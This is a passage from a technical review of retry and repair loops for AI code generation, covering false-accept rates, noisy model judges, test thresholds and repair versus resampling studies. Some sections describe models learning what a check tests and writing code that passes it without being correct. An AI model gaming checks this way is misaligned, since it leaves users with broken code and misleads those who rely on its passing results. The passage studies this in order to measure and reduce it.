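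In one experiment, most models generated at least 200 programs per HumanEval task. Programs were accepted if they passed the original tests and counted as right if they passed the extended tests. One accepted program was meant to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also converted decimals to whole numbers. It passed because the original tests used only whole numbers. For several weaker models, the share of accepted programs that were right was lower than GPT-4o's first-attempt success rate. More attempts could not close that gap, because they don't raise the share of accepted programs that are right.

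Stroebl and colleagues then added a penalty for wrong code. A right program earned 1 point, a wrong one lost a set number of points, and returning no program scored 0. When the penalty was 4 points, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models shown, even though making an attempt did not itself lose points. When the penalty was high enough, the best choice was not to use the model at all.

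The cause was the sorting by difficulty described above. In their simplified model of Llama 3.1 8B, 58% of the tasks are easy, with an 87% success rate, and 42% are hard, with a 13% success rate. The check accepts every correct program and 25% of wrong ones, so accepted code is right 96% of the time on easy tasks and 37% on hard ones. If accepting a wrong program does as much harm as accepting a right one does good, a second attempt is worth making on average, since it still solves some easy tasks, but a third is not. With the same weighting, in the equal mixture tabulated earlier, the fourth attempt is just worth making, with 51% of its accepted code right, and the fifth does more harm than good.

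Stroebl and colleagues used short exercises with human-written tests and assumed that the tests never rejected correct code. Much of the effect came from a subset of tasks with poor tests. Wrong code increased steeply with more attempts for some models and gradually for others, and they could not explain the difference. They studied only resampling, so their limit does not apply directly to a loop that improves *p* by telling the model what went wrong.

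### Later extensions

*T1* (2025) proves that when a model is right half the time and the best-scoring of several outputs is chosen, a verifier that is better at rejecting wrong outputs always increases the chance of choosing a right one. The paper uses this result to justify checking small models' answers with tools, such as by running code. The result also supports the 2024 argument, because it shows that improving the check raises a limit that resampling can't raise.

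Iyengar's 2026 paper proves the formula at the start of this section for a system that generates a fixed number of programs and picks at random among those that pass. Its method, SPLIT, estimates the quantities in the formula from a small labelled sample. SPLIT came within 0.8 percentage points of the best possible use of the budget in every setting tested. Each fixed rule, such as always using the strongest model, fell at least 2.5 points short in at least one setting.

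One of Iyengar's findings seems to contradict Stroebl and colleagues, but the two papers measure different things. Iyengar reports the share of *wrong* programs that pass, which is *f*, while Stroebl and colleagues mostly report the share of *passing* programs that are wrong. Iyengar found that HumanEval's original tests accepted 1.5% of wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, but 31% of those from GPT-4o. Iyengar calls this a replication of the 2024 result, in which weaker models produced more false accepts.

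A stronger model can produce a smaller share of wrong code among its accepted programs even when its wrong programs pass the check more often. For example, if a check accepts all correct programs, a strong model that is right 88% of the time and whose wrong programs pass at a rate *f* of 31% will have errors in about 4% of its accepted programs. For a weak model that is right 10% of the time and has an *f* of 1.5%, the figure is about 12%. The strong model's errors are harder to catch, probably because they are closer to a correct solution, so the old value of *f* may not apply after a developer switches to a stronger model.

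### Noisy scores and the best of several

Many thresholds apply to a score rather than a simple pass or fail. A model judge might rate a program out of 10 and give the same program a different rating the next time. Suppose a program's true quality is 5, the threshold is 6, and each score contains random error with a standard deviation of 1. A single score reaches the threshold 16% of the time. The chance that at least one of five scores does so is:

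```
1 − (1 − 0.159)^5 = 0.58
```

The loop passes a program 58% of the time without any improvement in quality, whether it rescores one program five times or generates five equally good programs and scores each once. If the loop instead averaged five independent scores of one program, the random error would shrink and the program would pass only about 1% of the time.

Tests can also be *flaky*, meaning that they sometimes pass and sometimes fail on the same code, for example because they depend on timing. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends recording every rerun of a flaky check as a new verification of the same version of the code. The record then shows how many runs it took to get a pass, which a log of only the final verdicts would omit.

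Keeping the highest-scoring program causes a related distortion. If five programs all have a true quality of 5, the best of their five scores averages about 6.2. Picking the top scorer still helps when the programs differ in quality. If their true quality also varies with a standard deviation of 1, the winner's score averages about 6.6 and its true quality about 5.8, so half of the apparent gain is real. Scoring the winner again and reporting only the new score removes the inflation.

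This problem affects Paltenghi and Chandra's results. Their loop keeps the best of up to four versions of a specification, and the mean score rises from 5.06 to 5.74 out of 6. They state that the mean cannot fall "by construction", since each task keeps its highest score. When they rebuilt programs three times from unchanged specifications, a task's scores varied with an average standard deviation of 0.49. If that variation were roughly normal, the best of four runs from an unchanged specification would average about half a point above the mean, compared with the reported gain of 0.68.

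The estimate is rough because scores cannot exceed 6. In the first round, the mean for the 31 failing tasks also rose from 3.93 to 4.68 before the loop chose between the old and new versions, which is some evidence of real improvement. However, those tasks entered the loop because they scored low, and some would have scored higher on a second try anyway. A fair comparison would give unchanged specifications the same number of runs and keep the best.

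Averaging or voting removes only errors that differ from one score to the next. Iyengar compared a single call, made to a randomly chosen model judge, with a majority vote over nine calls. On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of the eight judges. Voting raised acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and of right ones from 93.1% to 95.5%, and overall success barely changed. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, voting cut acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised overall success by 1.2 to 4.8 points, depending on how many answers the judges could choose from. More votes help if the judges make different mistakes, and a developer can't tell whether they do without checking some answers by hand.

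### All the tests, or most of them?

A threshold on the share of tests passed counts every test equally. Suppose the `median` function has ten tests, nine using odd-length lists and one using an even-length list. The faulty first attempt, which always returns a middle element, passes nine, so a 90% threshold would accept it even though it fails the only test for one of the two cases the function must handle.

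Combined scores can hide failures in the same way. Paltenghi and Chandra award up to 3 points for the share of tests passed, up to 2 for the share of written conditions met, and 1 for a model judge's overall approval. In one of their analyses, they count 5.5 as a pass. A program could reach that score with a quarter of its conditions unmet, and a single condition can matter a good deal. One in their example requires a failed read to count separately from a failed delete. Their loop avoids the problem by requiring the maximum score, 6.0.

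Requiring every test to pass has its own cost when some tests are wrong. If each of ten tests independently has a 10% chance of expecting the wrong answer, a correct program faces these odds:

| Threshold | Correct programs rejected |
|---|---|
| All 10 tests | 65% |
| At least 9 of 10 | 26% |
| At least 8 of 10 | 7% |

As the previous section showed, tests written by a model can contain errors at about this rate. Lowering the threshold to 80% would accept most of the correct programs, but also any program that fails only one or two sound tests. A better compromise is to require programs to pass every test that a person has confirmed and apply a percentage threshold only to the rest.

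Adding tests also reduces false accepts less than it would if each test caught errors independently. *Pareto Optimal Code Generation* (2025) measured this for two small models on CodeContests, a set of competition problems. A single random test let through 80% of one model's wrong programs and 86% of the other's. Ten tests let through 51% and 60%, compared with the roughly 10% and 23% expected if the tests were independent. Wrong programs that pass one test are likely to pass others like it, so adding different kinds of tests should help more than adding more of the same kind.

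A stricter check can be worse for a single attempt but better over several. *Multi-Agent Code Verification via Information Theory* (2025) reports two settings for a tool that inspects code without running it. The strict setting caught 76% of faulty programs and flagged 50% of good ones, while the relaxed setting caught 42% and flagged 20%. The next table shows the formula's results with these rates for a model that is right 30% of the time.

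| Setting | Right / wrong code after 1 attempt | Right / wrong code after 5 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Strict (s = 0.50, f = 0.24) | 15% / 17% | 40% / 45% |
| Relaxed (s = 0.80, f = 0.58) | 24% / 41% | 37% / 62% |

The relaxed setting delivers more correct programs with one attempt, but the strict setting delivers more with five, because retries can make up for false rejects. With five attempts, the strict setting also delivers far fewer wrong programs. Both settings still deliver more wrong programs than correct ones, so neither is good enough alone.

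Iyengar observed the same shift on SWE-bench Verified, where a model judge scored an agent's changes. With one attempt, rejecting every change that scored below 0.5 cut the share of problems solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the judge rejected some correct changes and the agent could not try again. SPLIT therefore used no threshold for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two attempts, and a stricter one for four or more.

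Retries make up for a false reject only if the next correct program has a fresh chance to pass. It does if the judge errs at random, but not if a fixed test has the wrong expected answer. Stroebl and colleagues thought it unclear whether tests that reject every correct solution occur in practice. The SWE-bench tests that require an unstated function name come close. Such defects are also easy to misdiagnose. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports an audit that found 28 defects in the checks for a benchmark on reviving old software. Of these, 24 caused false rejects and 2 caused false accepts. The researchers had first blamed the model in all but one case.

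### Where the attempts are not independent

The formula assumes that attempts are independent and that *f* is the same for each. But repeated attempts at one task often resemble each other. Paltenghi and Chandra compared pairs of programs rebuilt from the same specification, on a scale where identical text scores 1. Similarity was 0.86 when both programs failed and 0.89 when both passed. They conclude that a vague specification leads separate runs to the same wrong solution. *Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?* (2026) also found that repeated outputs showed only a few distinct behaviours.

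If a model writes the same wrong program each time, a fixed test suite will either accept it on the first attempt or reject it every time. Retrying then wastes money but produces fewer false accepts than the formula predicts. Suppose, as an extreme case, that a check with a 10% false-accept rate accepts every wrong program on one task in ten and none on the others. For the harder type of task, twenty attempts would then deliver wrong code for about 10% of tasks instead of 77%, and right code for 29% instead of 15%.

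Real checks probably fall between these two cases. On CodeContests, Iyengar found that the public tests accepted no wrong programs for most tasks but a large share for a few. The 77% is therefore more useful as a warning about what an average error rate can hide than as a forecast. Extra attempts do much more harm when false accepts are spread across tasks than when they are concentrated in a few, so a developer needs to know which is happening.

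The model and the check can also share a mistake, as when one language model misreads the task and then writes both the program and the tests. *Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?* acknowledges a version of this problem. It judged code against a simulator from the same project, built by the same author and family of models from the same understanding of the system. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) cites a related finding that generated tests tend to record what a program does rather than what its developer intended. For such tests, *f* is high from the first attempt, and voting or retrying with the same model is unlikely to lower it.

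Repair breaks the assumption in another way, because the prompt now contains information about the check. Ideally this raises *p*, as it did in the median example. But the model may also learn what the check tests and write code that passes without being correct, which raises *f*. Suppose feedback raises the success rate on the harder task from 2% to 6% and the false-accept rate from 10% to 40%. The chance that the next attempt passes rises from 12% to 43%, so the loop appears to work far better, but the share of accepted code that is correct falls from 16% to 13%.

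## What should change between one attempt and the next?

When a program fails its check, the revision step can include up to four things in the next prompt: the task description, the failed code, the evidence of failure and an explanation of that evidence. Which of these it includes determines what information the model can use in its next attempt and which mistakes it is likely to repeat.

The delivery script from earlier should print the mean delivery time from a file of eight orders. It prints 30.0 because it counts two cancelled orders as deliveries that took zero minutes. Suppose the validator now tests for the correct answer, 40.0, so the script fails.

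### Five ways to write the next prompt

*Resampling* sends the original task again.

```
Write a Python script that reads deliveries.csv and prints
the mean delivery time in minutes.
```

Resampling discards the failed code and everything the test revealed, so the next attempt can't copy a mistake from the last one, and the prompt stays short. It relies on randomness in how the model picks each word, so a developer who sets that randomness to zero will get much the same program every time. Resampling also can't supply missing information. Nothing in this prompt indicates that a zero means a cancelled order, so most new scripts will probably print 30.0 again.

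*Repair with the raw error* adds the failed code and the tool output.

```
{original task}

This script failed its test:
{failed script}

Test output:
AssertionError: expected 40.0, got 30.0

Return a corrected script.
```

The model now has the evidence but has to work out the cause itself. It may stay too close to the failed script when a different approach would be better. Because the prompt contains the expected answer, the model could also write a script that prints 40.0 whatever the file contains.

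*Repair with an explanation* adds a diagnosis, which can come from the same model, another model or a person.

```
{original task}

This script failed its test:
{failed script}

The test expected 40.0, but the script printed 30.0. Two rows
have a time of 0 minutes, which pulls the mean down. They are
probably cancelled orders. Leave them out of the calculation.
```

With a correct diagnosis, the model doesn't have to work out the cause from the symptom. If the explanation had wrongly given rounding as the cause, the next script would probably have rounded differently and failed again.

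*Instruction rewriting* changes the task description and leaves out the failed code and the error.

```
Write a Python script that reads deliveries.csv and prints
the mean delivery time in minutes. A time of 0 means that the
customer cancelled the order. Leave cancelled orders out.
```

The lesson is now part of the task, so it also helps anyone who generates the script again later. But the rewriter may change what the user asked for. For example, an instruction to print the mean of the six longest times would also produce 40.0 for this file, but it would be wrong for a file with a different number of cancellations.

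*A fresh start with a summary* keeps the original task and a few findings, and discards the code and the rest of the conversation.

```
{original task}

Notes from earlier attempts:
- Averaging all eight rows gives 30.0. The correct answer is 40.0.
- Two rows have a time of 0 minutes.
```

Replacing earlier attempts with a summary is most useful after several rounds, when old programs and error messages fill much of the prompt. But the summary may omit something important or record a guess as a fact, and the model no longer has the evidence to check it on the next attempt.

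### Does it help to show the failed code?

Most experiments on repair put the failed code, the error and the request for a correction into one prompt, so it is unclear which part helped or did harm. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, 2026) separated them. The experiment used three small models, with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, and Python exercises from HumanEval and MBPP. It covered 290 task-model pairs in which all eight of the model's earlier samples had failed the task's visible tests.

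Each unit received four attempts with each of five kinds of prompt. A unit counted as solved with a given kind of prompt if at least one of the four programs passed both the visible tests and a larger set of tests that never appeared in a prompt. Prompts that included failed code showed the program that had passed the most visible tests so far. The "executed facts" were up to six of the tests that program had failed, written as inputs with their required outputs. A placebo prompt replaced these facts with the same number of generic statements, such as that identical inputs always give identical results.

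| Added to the task description | Mean prompt length (characters) | Units solved, out of 290 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (resampling) | 406 | 26 (9.0%) |
| Failed code and executed facts | 1,483 | 26 (9.0%) |
| Executed facts only | 655 | 15 (5.2%) |
| Failed code and generic statements (placebo) | 1,476 | 11 (3.8%) |
| Failed code only | 1,290 | 8 (2.8%) |

Showing the model only the failed code solved fewer units than resampling, which shows it nothing from the failed attempt. Of the units that only one of the two methods solved, resampling solved 25 and the failed-code prompt solved 7 (p = 0.002 after correction for three comparisons).

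Adding the executed facts recovered the whole loss. The prompt with code and facts solved 21 units that the code-only prompt missed and missed 3 that the code-only prompt solved, a net gain of 18. The placebo recovered only 3 of the 18 units, which suggests that the content of the facts mattered more than having a longer prompt with a list in it. The facts also don't seem to have encouraged programs that merely fitted the visible tests. The code-and-facts prompt solved 74% of the units where it produced a program that passed the visible tests, compared with 62% for resampling.

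The repair prompt with code plus facts only tied with resampling, at 26 units each. Both prompts solved 6 of the same units, and each solved 20 that the other did not. A follow-up experiment suggests that this small overlap is more likely due to chance than to each prompt suiting a different kind of task. İşcan added only one instruction to the resampling prompt, which said that the solution had failed and that the model should write a corrected, different one. This prompt solved 23 units, but only 8 of them were among the 26 that resampling had solved, so two almost identical prompts overlapped nearly as little as resampling and repair did.

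In the same follow-up, the model solved 23 units with the instruction alone, which was not detectably different from resampling, but only 8 when the prompt also contained the failed code. The harm could come from the code itself or from the extra length. İşcan suggests anchoring, in which a wrong program in the prompt makes the next one more similar to it, but did not measure this directly. An incidental result is consistent with anchoring. When compared with programs from an earlier run on the same tasks with different random seeds, 32 programs written from prompts with failed code (17 with code only, 15 with code and facts) were exact matches, while no resampled program was.

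There are several reasons not to generalise from these results:

- The models are tiny by current standards, and the units were ones they had already failed eight times. Larger models may make better use of their failed code.
- İşcan first noticed the two main effects in an earlier run on the same 290 units. The later run generated new programs but did not test new tasks.
- A separate sample of 60 units gave much weaker results. Resampling beat failed code by a net 1 unit, and so did code plus facts. The comparison with the placebo changed direction, with the placebo ahead by 2. Only four units separated those two prompts, so the sample is too small to overturn the main result, but it gives no support to the claim that the facts' content made the difference.
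- The prompts had equal numbers of attempts, but not equal costs. Code plus facts used prompts more than three times as long as resampling, so a tie in solved units favours resampling on price.
- The study plan was an internal, time-stamped document instead of an entry in a public registry, and outsiders can get the data only on request.

Even with these limits, the result is a good reason to test any repair prompt against resampling with the same number of attempts. A comparison with the first attempt alone can't show whether the feedback helped or the model just had more chances. If a loop does keep the failed code, it should also include the tests that the code failed.

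### When should the loop discard the code?

It seems sensible to keep a program that nearly works and discard one that doesn't work at all. İşcan's main results initially supported this. Resampling solved 8 more units than code plus facts when the best earlier program had failed every visible test. Code plus facts solved 10 more than resampling when that program had passed at least a third of the tests but not all.

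İşcan noticed this split only after the experiment, then ran new attempts on 69 of the near misses. Code plus facts again beat resampling, by 6 units, but the plausible range ran from slightly worse to much better. It beat the placebo by a net of only 1 unit, and a prompt that recorded the program's actual outputs and errors also beat its own placebo by 1 unit. The rule is still reasonable, but these data don't establish it, and they don't show whether the facts or just the form of the prompt produced the gain.

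Another possible signal is the number of failed rounds. In *debugging decay*, repairs succeed less often as a conversation continues. Old programs and error messages accumulate, and each new attempt may repeat an approach that already failed. İşcan's results seem at first to show this decay. The table gives the number of units first solved in each round.

| Prompt | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
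|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed code and executed facts | 7 | 10 | 4 | 5 |
| Resampling | 4 | 4 | 7 | 11 |

Resampling uses the same prompt in every round, so its apparent improvement can only be chance, and chance could equally explain the fall in the other row. Sorting by difficulty, described in the previous section, can also produce a fall even if the conversation does no harm, because the easier tasks leave the loop first. These results therefore don't establish that a loop should repair twice and then resample. To isolate decay, an experimenter would have to take tasks stuck at the same round and compare continuing the conversation with starting again.

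A fresh start can still carry over findings from earlier attempts. The nearest test of whether this helps is İşcan's facts-only prompt, which kept the failed tests but withheld the code. It solved 15 units, while resampling solved 26. A difference this large in either direction would occur by chance about 9% of the time, so the result is only suggestive. The prompt also listed test cases without recording which approaches had failed or why, so a good summary might do better. Still, the result shows that carrying over true findings isn't automatically better than starting with nothing.

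### Does an explanation help?

An explanation can only help if it contains something the coding model did not already have or would not have worked out. Asking a model to reconsider its answer provides no new evidence. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, reports that such self-correction can make answers worse, and that almost all recent systems instead base their criticism on an external source, such as the results of running the code.

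*CodeGrad* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a second model as the source of feedback. A small coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, writes a program, and a critic model reviews it for correctness, input and output format, efficiency and missing cases. The system turns the review into a list of edits, such as replacing three nested loops with a single pass through the data. The coding model then revises the program, and this cycle can happen up to twice. The critic does not change the task description.

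Zhang and colleagues tried two critics, with and without permission to run small pieces of code. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Critic | HumanEval, extended tests | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.1 | 14.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, reading only | 71.3 | 16.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, able to run code | 72.6 | 16.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, reading only | 75.6 | 25.1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, able to run code | 81.7 | 20.1 |

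The better critic produced much larger gains. With code execution, it did better on HumanEval but solved about nine fewer of the 175 LiveCodeBench problems. Zhang and colleagues suggest that isolated snippets don't closely resemble competition problems, which have strict time limits and exchange data through standard input and output. A snippet can run correctly and still mislead the critic about the whole program. Execution results are therefore useful only if the test conditions resemble the real ones.

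The experiment doesn't show that the explanations caused all of the gain. The baseline had one attempt, while the other configurations could revise twice, and the experiment didn't include a comparison with resampling. GPT-4.1-mini may also have been able to solve many of the problems on its own, so its list of edits could have given the weaker model the solution.

### Reviewing afterwards or planning beforehand

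A second model can also give its advice before any code exists. In *Review Beats Planning*, Miller (2026) compared the two arrangements, neither of which runs the code. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B wrote the code, and Qwen3-32B, a larger general-purpose model, advised it. In plan-then-code, the larger model suggests an algorithm and lists special cases, and the coder follows the plan. In review-then-fix, the coder writes a program first, the larger model looks for bugs, and the coder revises the program once if the larger model finds any.

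| Configuration | HumanEval problems solved, extended tests |
|---|---|
| Coder alone | 78.0% |
| Plan-then-code | 75.6% |
| Larger model alone | 84.1% |
| Review-then-fix | 87.8% |

A review can identify a mistake the coder has already made, whereas a plan has to anticipate it. Miller examined 15 problems that the coder solved alone but failed with a plan. In seven, the plan suggested a library function and the coder used it without importing the library. In five, the coder introduced a bug while turning a sound plan into code. In two, the plan covered cases that didn't exist, which made the program too complicated. In the last, the plan corrected the variable name `delimeter`, a deliberate misspelling in the task, so the program no longer matched its test.

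A loop that runs the code catches missing imports immediately, so planning might do at least as well as the coder alone in such a loop. Miller mentions giving the coder a list of allowed imports when describing review-then-fix, but not when describing planning. If only review-then-fix had the list, part of the 12-point gap came from the list.

The advantage over the larger model working alone, six problems out of 164, is also uncertain. Miller turned on the larger model's reasoning mode, which lets it work through a problem before answering, for planning and reviewing, but turned it off when the model solved problems alone. A fair test of the pairing would leave reasoning on throughout.

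The gain from review was much smaller on MBPP, where the score rose from 67.5% to 69.8% on the extended tests. HumanEval tasks come with detailed descriptions and worked examples, while a typical MBPP task has one line of description and one example. Miller argues that a reviewer needs a clear statement of what the code should do before it can recognise a bug. This explanation is plausible, although the benchmarks differ in other ways too.

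If vague descriptions are the problem, a model could try to improve them. Miller had the larger model add examples, data types and special cases to each description before the review. This solved one more HumanEval problem and left the MBPP score unchanged. The model had only the original description to work from, so it could add detail but no new information about what the user wanted.

### AfterVibe: rewriting the specification

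*AfterVibe*, the system of Paltenghi and Chandra, rewrites instructions with much more information. It starts from code that already exists, along with the conversation in which a developer and a coding agent produced it. The aim is to recover a written specification good enough for another agent to build the same thing. It works as follows:

1. A model reads the code change and the conversation and writes a specification. This covers the purpose of the change, the essential design decisions, any facts that an implementer could not find in the codebase, and a checklist of required behaviour.
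2. A fresh agent receives this specification and the codebase as it was before the change. It writes the change again without seeing the original code or the conversation.
3. The three graders described in the previous section score the result out of 6.0. The model judge among them compares the new code with the original as a whole.
4. If the score is below 6.0, a model rewrites the specification. It receives the old specification, the original code, the rebuilt code, a condition that the rebuilt code failed and the grader's reason for failing it.
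5. Another fresh agent builds the code from the new specification. The loop allows up to three rounds of rewriting.

A fresh agent is important because one that had seen the failed code or the grader's comments could fix the code while the specification stayed unclear. A fresh agent receives the lesson from the failed attempt only if the rewriter has put it into the specification.

The test grader may also adapt a test when the rebuilt code uses a different function name or import path, but it may not change the expected results. This should prevent false rejections like those in SWE-bench Verified, where some tests required unstated function names. The conditions come from the conversation, the original code and the developer's summary. They stay fixed while the specification changes, so the rewriter can't improve the score by weakening them.

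A specification can include details that a developer's summary omits. In one task, a developer had changed a tool that deletes leftover records to make it first check which records existed. The developer's summary described this accurately, but an agent working from it alone scored 0.5. The agent's code did not compile because the summary omitted a necessary change to the project's dependencies. The code also treated a failed read as a failed delete. An agent working from AfterVibe's specification, which covered both points, scored 6.0. Across all tasks, specifications averaged 5.06 before any rewriting, compared with 4.23 for the developers' summaries.

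An ordinary output-validation loop can't use this procedure, because it has no correct program to show the rewriter. AfterVibe's results are also hard to interpret because the rewriter sees the original code, and a specification can raise the score by including details copied from the solution. To examine this, Paltenghi and Chandra tested three styles of specification without rewriting.

| Style | Mean length (characters) | Distinctive names and values copied from the original code | Mean score |
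|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 2,117 | 24% | 4.81 |
| Standard | 6,960 | 39% | 5.06 |
| Detailed, with code and file names | 11,836 | 63% | 5.55 |

The more a specification copied from the code, the better the rebuilt code scored. The rewriting prompt tells the model not to include names from the code unless an implementer would need them and couldn't discover them. But Paltenghi and Chandra don't report how much the rewritten specifications copied, so it's unclear whether those specifications explained the developer's intention better or just revealed more of the code.

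The rewriting prompt also has a smaller gap. It has a place for a failed condition but not for a failed test, even though a failed test alone can put a task below 6.0. After a failed test, the rewriter has to infer the problem from the two versions of the code.

AfterVibe's reported score can't fall, because the loop keeps the highest-scoring specification for each task. If a task scores 4.0 at first and then 5.2, 4.6 and 3.9 after three rewrites, its reported score stays at 5.2 from the first rewrite on, even though the last two rewrites scored lower. Among the 31 tasks that entered the loop, the average best score reached 4.99 after one round, 5.34 after two and 5.51 after three. The first-round rewrites alone averaged 4.68, and keeping the old version wherever it had scored higher raised that to 4.99.

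Returning the version with the best score is sensible if the score is reliable, because a later revision can undo an earlier improvement. Self-Refine returns the latest version, so it has no protection against this. To find out whether rewriting works, a developer should also record the score of every new version, including those the loop discards.

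## How much do extra rounds help, and when do they make the code worse?

Repairing failed programs almost always increases the number that pass after the first attempt, but only a comparison with resampling on the same budget shows how much of the gain comes from repair itself. Extra rounds can also break code that worked or introduce faults that the check doesn't cover.

### Repair and resampling on equal budgets

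In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) compared repairing failed programs with drawing fresh samples, using GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Code Llama 13B, all now long out of date. Each model wrote several programs for a task, and the harness ran them on the task's tests. For each failed program, the model wrote a short explanation of the failure and a repaired version. The number of fresh samples in the comparison equalled the total number of first attempts and repairs.

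On APPS, a set of interview and competition problems, whether repair helped GPT-4 depended on the split between first attempts and repairs. Ten first attempts with one repair each (up to 20 programs) gave a success rate 1.05 times that of 20 fresh samples. Two first attempts with ten repairs each (up to 22 programs) gave 0.97 times the rate of 22 fresh samples. Olausson and colleagues reason that a larger set of first attempts is more likely to include a nearly correct program, which is the easiest kind to repair.

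Even the best ways of dividing the budget beat resampling by at most 8% for GPT-4 on APPS, and by at most 10% for Code Llama and 3% for GPT-3.5 on HumanEval. With small budgets, resampling often did as well or better. Models tend to repair code most reliably on tasks they can also solve from scratch, so the two success rates rise together, and it is hard to predict which will be higher.

Better explanations made a larger difference. When a stronger model explained the failures, repair beat both resampling and repair based on the weaker model's own explanations at every budget. In a small trial, the share of GPT-4's repairs that passed rose from 33.3% to 52.6% when human programmers explained its failures. As with CodeGrad's critic, some of that benefit may come from explanations that give away the solution.

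### Seven newer models with up to five attempts

*How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026) tested repair on seven models, most from 2025. When a program failed the benchmark's tests, the next prompt contained the task, the latest program and the error message. Each model had up to four rounds of repair after its first attempt. The table gives the cumulative percentage of problems solved at three points.

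| Model | HumanEval: first attempt | After 2 repairs | After 4 repairs | MBPP: first attempt | After 2 repairs | After 4 repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.1 | 75.6 | 76.8 | 55.6 | 69.6 | 71.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.9 | 90.9 | 93.3 | 67.7 | 89.5 | 90.7 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 75.6 | 87.2 | 89.6 | 65.4 | 80.5 | 83.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 87.2 | 92.7 | 93.9 | 72.0 | 88.7 | 92.6 |
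| Qwen3 32B | 87.8 | 92.1 | 92.7 | 70.8 | 85.6 | 88.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.6 | 95.7 | 96.3 | 63.8 | 91.8 | 93.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.2 | 86.6 | 90.2 | 66.5 | 89.1 | 92.2 |

Every model improved, by 4.9 to 17.1 points on HumanEval and by 16.0 to 30.0 points on MBPP. The first two repair rounds accounted for 76% to 95% of each gain. On HumanEval, models eventually repaired between 30% (Llama 3.1 8B) and 73% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) of their initial failures.

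Repair rates also depended on the type of error. On HumanEval, the models repaired about 77% of name errors, in which the code refers to something undefined, and about 66% of syntax errors. They repaired only about 45% of assertion errors, in which the program runs but returns a wrong result. A wrong result is harder to trace than an undefined name because it can come from anywhere in the program's logic. Assertion errors, the hardest type to repair, were also the most common failure for all seven models. On MBPP, where the programs are shorter, the models repaired about 63% of assertion errors.

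Arimbur also compared three repair prompts on HumanEval, each with two rounds of repair. The first contained only the error and a request for a correction. In the second, Arimbur asked the model to explain the bug in a sentence or two before fixing it, and in the third, to reason step by step from the meaning of the error to its cause and then to the fix. The table gives each prompt's gain over the first attempt in percentage points.

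| Model | Error only | Explain, then fix | Reason in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.8 | 10.4 | 11.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.7 | 11.0 | 12.2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | not run | 9.1 | 10.4 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3.7 | 6.1 | 7.3 |

Reasoning in steps gave the largest gain for every model, but the size of its advantage is uncertain. The difference between reasoning in steps and explaining is only about two problems per model, and results varied between runs. Llama 3.3 70B gained 6.7 points with the error-only prompt in this comparison but 8.0 points with the same prompt and number of rounds in the main experiment. Its first-attempt score ranged from 81.1% to 84.1% across the three runs, even though the repair prompt can't affect the first attempt.

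### What these gains measure

Arimbur concludes that repair improves every model, but the scoring almost guarantees this. A problem counts as solved once any attempt passes, and the loop then stops, so extra rounds can't lower the score. Even a very poor repair method would have raised it a little by chance.

The same tests produced the error messages and decided the final score, so a program could pass by fitting those tests, and there were no held-out tests to detect this. This design also explains an apparent conflict with Chen, Tao and colleagues, whose models got worse after revising their code. Arimbur attributes the difference to newer models, but the earlier models were working from tests they had written themselves.

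Some of the largest gains came from correcting the format of the answer rather than the program. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved only 73.2% of HumanEval on its first attempt because the reasoning it wrote around its code sometimes kept the software from extracting the code correctly. Arimbur ran Qwen3 both with and without its reasoning mode, which shows the effect more clearly.

| Qwen3 32B on HumanEval | First attempt | After 4 repairs | Gain |
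|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning off | 87.8% | 92.7% | 4.9 points |
| Reasoning on | 75.0% | 89.0% | 14.0 points |

With reasoning on, repair raised the score by almost three times as much, but the final score was lower. Much of the gain came from fixing syntax errors that the extraction software had caused. A large gain can therefore reflect a poor first attempt, so final scores are a better basis than gains for choosing between loops.

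The best evidence on repair itself is a comparison with resampling for four of the models, in which each method had five attempts at each HumanEval problem.

| Model | First attempt | Repair, 5 attempts | Resampling, 5 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.1% | 76.8% | 79.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.9% | 93.3% | 90.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 75.6% | 89.6% | 86.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 87.8% | 92.7% | 92.7% |

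Repair raised Llama 3.3 70B's score by 10.4 points and resampling raised it by 8.0, so the error messages account for at most 2.4 points (four problems) of the gain. With repair, Scout solved six more problems than with resampling, Qwen3 solved the same number, and the smallest model solved five fewer. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the error messages, because repair used a temperature of 0, which makes the model's output as predictable as possible, while resampling used 0.8. The differences are also small and come from single runs, so the results don't establish that either method is better.

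Arimbur also reports that repair used 11% to 54% fewer tokens than resampling. However, the resampling totals appear to count all five programs for every problem, while repair stopped once a program passed. For Llama 3.3 70B, resampling used 231,000 tokens, or about 280 for each of 820 programs (five for each of 164 problems), which is plausible for one short exercise and its solution. If resampling had also stopped once a program passed, and its first attempts had succeeded as often as those in the repair run, it would have needed at most 276 programs, or about 78,000 tokens, compared with 112,000 for repair. By the same estimate, resampling would also have used fewer tokens than repair for the other three models.

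HumanEval and MBPP are also easy for these models, which may have seen the problems in training. On 50 harder problems from LiveCodeBench, repair raised the pass rate from 10% to 12% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 8% to 10% for Qwen3 and from 6% to 14% for Scout. Gemini 2.5 Flash's pass rate rose from 0% to 16%, partly because its first attempts had trouble with the required input and output format.

### Harder problems and loops that don't converge

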